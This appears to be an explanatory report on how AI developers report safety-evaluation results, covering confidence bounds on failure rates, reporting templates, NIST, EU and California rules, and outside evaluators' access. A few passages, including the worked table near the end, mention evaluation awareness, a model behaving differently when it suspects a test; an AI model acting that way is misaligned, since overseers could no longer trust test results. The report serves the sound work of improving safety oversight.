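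A score that pools results from different numbers of attempts partly reflects how the evaluators allotted the attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will solve a challenge 23% of the time with 5 attempts and 79% of the time with 30.

A failure rate reported only as "0%" may have been rounded down. Four failures in 1,000 trials become 0% when a developer rounds to the nearest whole percent. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3% if there were no failures in those trials and 0.9% if there were four.

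This comparison used the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it is not evidence of how common such reporting is. A developer that omitted a denominator in one place may have given it elsewhere.

### Audits and reporting templates

Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result across all nine gave exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate, presumably the 4 in 328 prompts from the Claude 2 card. None of the disclosures reported the correlation between related trials, so readers could not tell how much independent information the prompts provided. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and its newest document dates from May 2025. The intervals in the Astra card suggest that some reporting has improved since then.

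Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and category of harm. Some fields record counts, such as trials, failures and replies per prompt. Others cover the error in the estimate, how well the procedure separates unsafe models from acceptable ones, and how much the result changes with rephrased prompts and unfamiliar attacks.

The "claim licensed" field, which gives the strongest conclusion that the test supports, would change system cards most. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts supports only an upper bound of one in 174 on the rate of a harm, even if the true rate is one in 10,000 requests. Kaur wants the developer to state that bound instead of reporting that it observed no harmful outputs. If the harm is too rare for any practical benchmark to detect, the developer should say that clean results cannot rule it out and name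 the other evidence it relies on.

Kaur says that a laboratory already has all the data the template requires. That is true of the counts but doubtful for some other fields. In one, the laboratory must report how far the test prompts are from each kind of real traffic, including attacks. A developer with years of logs might have enough real attacks for the comparison, but a new company or an outside evaluator would not.

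The template also contains a mistake that would overstate the effective sample size of many benchmarks. The formula should use the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts, but the template defines that number as the replies per prompt. A developer that collected one reply to each of 1,000 prompts, written from 20 prompt templates, would enter 1 and report an effective sample of 1,000. With a correlation of 0.1 within each prompt template, the correct figure is about 169.

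STREAM, published in 2025, is a more specialized standard for chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test represents, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on it, and how the results affected their conclusions. STREAM covers dangerous capabilities, so it complements Kaur's template, which is designed for failure rates.

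*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes rules for one of the main machine-learning conferences and illustrates them with an invented submission. The submission uses 2,400 prompts and a panel of judges to support its claim that a model stays below a threshold for help with weapons. Its scope statement lists what was not measured: the judges' error rate, the difference between test and deployment, and the effect of evaluation awareness. A separate entry reports 90 days of monitoring without an escalating incident and labels this as context, not as a reason to release the model. Developers could adopt that label in system cards, where readers often have to guess which results the release decision depended on.

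The example also shows that a detailed form can be incomplete, since it gives the number of prompts for the main claim but not the number of failures. The invented paper's title credits refusal training with keeping the model below the threshold, but the testers had relaxed the model's refusals, so a low score would be little evidence of what refusal training achieves.

A second claim in the example is that training raised the refusal rate on part of HarmBench from 71% to 94%, a gain of 23 points with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 26.7. Even in the best case, where no prompt did worse after training, an interval that narrow requires about 500 independent prompts, and Kaur counts only 400 in all of HarmBench. The figures are invented, so the error is harmless, but a reader can detect it only because the example includes an interval.

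### What official standards ask for

Templates from researchers have no force unless developers or regulators adopt them. Four official texts have more standing.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. In Europe, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 is a law on frontier AI.

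| Text | Status | Legal force | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Voluntary | Methods and reporting for automated benchmarks |
| International Network guidance | Published July 2026 | Voluntary | Methods for automated capability tests |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Published July 2025 | Voluntary to sign, but a way to meet binding duties | Methods in general terms, and a detailed report to the regulator |
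| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binding, with civil penalties | Public disclosure |

None of the four sets a numerical evidence requirement for safety claims, such as a minimum number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

### The American draft and the international guidance

The NIST draft has three parts, on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. One of its reporting practices is to make qualified claims. For example, "The model refused 99% of 1,000 blunt requests in English, in one run with default settings" specifies what was tested, while "The model refuses 99% of harmful requests" does not. The draft also covers uncertainty, which another NIST report, AI 800-3, treats in much more detail.

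Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports qualifying claims and gives reasons to go further. Researchers there ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more than 500 times on benchmarks. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. They define reliability as whether an agent behaves consistently, handles small changes and can predict when it is likely to fail. A higher accuracy score therefore does not show that a developer's model has become more dependable.

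They recommend running each task several times and used five runs themselves. Five runs can reveal an agent that succeeds only half the time, but an agent that fails a task one time in ten will succeed on all five runs 59% of the time. Safety claims about rare failures therefore require many more runs.

The same comment proposes that evaluators qualify a claim by how people will use the system. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough when a person checks each result but inadequate when it acts alone. The researchers also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, because an average counts a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted database as the same kind of failure.

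The International Network gives more specific guidance on running a test. Evaluators who compare models should always score them the same way, but they may prompt each model differently to find out what it can do at its best. They should record every change to the procedure, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

The guidance also tells evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample. This works well for capability tests, where right and wrong answers are both common, but badly for rare harms. If 1% of replies are harmful, a representative sample of 500 will contain about five harmful ones. A grader that catches all five could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 45% of harmful replies. Evaluators should add a second sample of replies already known to be harmful.

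The guidance's omissions matter more for a release decision. It excludes red teaming, agentic evaluations, propensity evaluations and human uplift trials, which supply much of the evidence about dangerous models. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows every recommendation and obtains a sound score still has no official guidance on what a developer can claim from it.

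### What the European Code requires

The Code covers a much wider range of evidence. Its third appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result comes from what the evaluator was testing, not from a flaw in the setup. Evaluators must try to match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and they must test safeguards under attack to the extent that the release decision depends on them.

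The Code doesn't explain how to achieve the three kinds of rigor. Two months before it appeared, RAND published suggestions for promoting all three, from study design to documentation, but called them preliminary. In many places the Code requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". That phrase keeps the rules from going out of date but makes a breach hard to prove, because experts disagree about what the state of the art is.

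The Code requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk and to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for poor elicitation, safeguards that might fail and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Requiring developers to consider past accuracy is unusual and valuable. For example, OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in all nine categories where the errors were large, so a developer with that record should widen its margin. But the Code doesn't specify how wide a margin must be, and a developer may express the risk itself as a probability distribution or simply as "moderate".

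Before release, a signatory sends a Model Report to the European AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification for calling the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation behind them
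- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

The first two items are close to what Barnett and Thiergart proposed. Stating when a justification lapses is especially useful, because the regulator then knows when to ask for new evidence.

The five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but not to check its result. If 1% of the replies were harmful, five random ones would include at least one harmful reply only 4.9% of the time. The AI Office would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can request a larger set, and should routinely do so for rare harms.

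Developers can skip some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Small benchmarks cannot establish this because their margin of error is too large. If two models each score about 50% on 200 questions, and their results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference extends almost 10 points either way. The Code requires developers to allow for measurement error with a sufficiently wide margin. On a benchmark of this size, that margin would disqualify many models that are no more capable than the one already assessed.

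According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act's obligations apply to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

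### What California requires

SB 53 regulates what developers disclose but lets them choose their methods. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

The law defines a catastrophic harm as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how likely such a harm may be or how confident the developer must be. A developer could comply with a one-page summary that gives no sample size.

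SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This may eventually affect how companies describe tests that found no failures. "We observed no harmful outputs" can be true of a 50-prompt test even if the model fails 5% of the time, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the sentence is misleading because of what it omits. A company that published the number of prompts and the upper bound on the failure rate would be much safer from that charge.

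### Who can check the results

Reporting standards depend on someone being able to check whether a report is accurate. Outside evaluators need access to the model, enough time, freedom to publish and, for some claims, the developer's data.

The Code is strongest on access. Evaluation teams should get whatever technical access they need, including the model's reasoning where appropriate and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. Longer tests give outsiders time to design their own methods and fix errors, but they take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

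A developer required to use outside evaluators may proceed without them if it searches early for qualified ones, finds none, and takes the extra uncertainty into account. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search. This exception is reasonable while few organizations can do the work, but it gives developers little reason to help more of them get started.

In the United States, the government does some of the testing. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that NIST's AI center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Some testing can take place in classified environments, which lets evaluators examine weapons questions too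 sensitive to publish, but the public then has to trust the center's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

Keeping test questions private can also prevent models from training on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the same center, since renamed CAISSI. Max Fenkell of Scale says the questions are held out, so models should never have seen them. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain such question sets under controlled access. Outsiders still need a way to judge the quality of hidden questions, and it would help if evaluators published a small random sample and then retired those questions.

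Evaluators also need to be free to report bad results. For research on models already on the market, the Code protects independent evaluators from retaliation if they follow certain rules, and developers normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. A developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. For evaluations before release, the developer includes any available outside reports in its Model Report. The evaluators keep control over publication as far as their confidentiality duties allow, but those duties can be broad and the developer usually helps to write them.

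*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a company, like the team from Apollo Research at OpenAI. It describes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report. The second level is nearly worthless as evidence of safety, because readers learn nothing about the result from a company that would announce the review whatever it found.

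The developer and the evaluators should agree on the level of disclosure before the work starts. Suppose a model has a serious problem, and five outside teams each have an independent 30% chance of missing it. If all five must publish, the chance that the public sees five clean reports is 0.24%. If the developer can choose which reports to release, the chance that it has at least one clean report to release is 83%.

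Real use is the hardest thing for outsiders to check because the developer holds the conversations. OpenAI's simulated deployment was less accurate with public conversations than with recent private ones. The Code lists information that evaluation teams should receive, such as relevant training data, test sets and past results, but the list doesn't include records of real conversations, which developers have a good privacy reason to withhold.

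An embedded evaluator could work with the conversations on the company's computers and take away only the totals. Edwards also mentions a project by the NIST center and OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Either approach would let someone other than the developer confirm a rate of misbehavior in real use. Until one is adopted, outsiders will be least able to verify the forecasts that come closest to describing real use.

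### Whether detailed standards are premature

The main objection to stricter rules is that nobody knows enough to write them. A detailed rule could commit every developer to a method that later turns out to be poor. NIST says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. During the drafting of the European Code, at least one industry submission called for simpler, less prescriptive rules and voluntary outside assessment.

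Recent history gives this objection some support. METR's time-horizon tasks soon became too easy for the best models, and OpenAI has overhauled its deployment simulation. A law written in 2025 that required either method in its original form would already be out of date.

Fixed numbers also give developers an incentive to meet them with as little effort as possible. If a rule required 1,000 prompts, a developer could comply by rewording a handful of templates.

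One response is to let each organization design its own assessment. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, offers a four-stage procedure for building one out of separate tests and tools. This suits a hospital or a bank with its own purposes, but if every AI developer built a different assessment, regulators would find it even harder to compare their models.

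The objection is much weaker against reporting rules. A better grader or a new kind of attack will change how a developer runs a test, but readers will still need the number of trials, the number of failures, the version tested and the conditions. The developer has nearly all of this information as soon as the test ends, and Kaur points out that publishing an upper bound calculated from it costs a laboratory nothing. In medicine, investigators must register a trial's main outcome in advance but can choose the treatment. AI regulators could likewise require developers to state before a test what they will count and which result would stop the release.

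Full reporting has drawbacks. Publishing the prompts from a weapons test would help attackers, and a small company may struggle to complete 22 fields for every category of harm. Publishing the counts is much less risky than publishing the prompts, and a developer can send sensitive details only to a regulator, as the European Code allows. To reduce the work for small companies, a regulator could require all 22 fields only for the harms on which the release decision depends.

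It therefore makes sense to require the basic counts and conditions now, to keep advice about methods voluntary while the science develops, and to make developers state their own limits on acceptable risk. Regulators could set common limits later, when they have comparable reports to base them on.

### One result reported in full

A system card might contain a sentence like this invented one: "In extensive testing, the model almost never provided harmful assistance with chemical weapons." The table gives the same result in full, with invented figures.

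| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The share of first requests for help with a chemical weapon, sent in English as one message, that get a usable answer from the released product |
| Trials | 2,000 prompts, five from each of 400 templates, with one reply to each |
| Failures | 3 |
| Grader | A model flagged possible failures, and chemists read every flagged reply. In a separate check, the model flagged 180 of 200 replies known to be harmful |
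| Conditions | Release version, filters on, lowest reasoning setting, no tools |
| 95% upper bound | 0.39% if the prompts were independent, 0.43% with a correlation of 0.1 within templates, and about 0.5% after allowing for failures that the grader missed |
| Assumptions | Real requests resemble the test prompts, the model behaves no worse when it does not suspect a test, and the product stays the same |
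| Claim licensed | At most about 1 in 200 such requests will get a usable answer on the first attempt |

The first bound comes from the exact method for 3 failures in 2,000 independent trials. The second uses a beta-binomial model, which allows for correlated results among prompts from the same template. Kaur recommends this model over putting a reduced sample size into the exact method. Dividing 0.43% by the grader's 90% sensitivity gives 0.48%, and allowing for error in the sensitivity estimate raises the bound to about 0.5%.

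The claim does not cover people who rephrase a request after a refusal, hold a long conversation or write in another language. It also doesn't cover the model without its filters. To claim that the product is safe against determined attackers, the developer needs a red-team result that includes how many hours the attackers spent and how often they succeeded against a weaker system.

The full version is also much less reassuring than the original sentence. If people send the product 10,000 such requests, the best estimate is that about 17 will get a usable answer, and the data are compatible with about 50. For chemical weapons, those numbers would be a strong reason to delay the release or restrict access, but readers couldn't tell that from "almost never".
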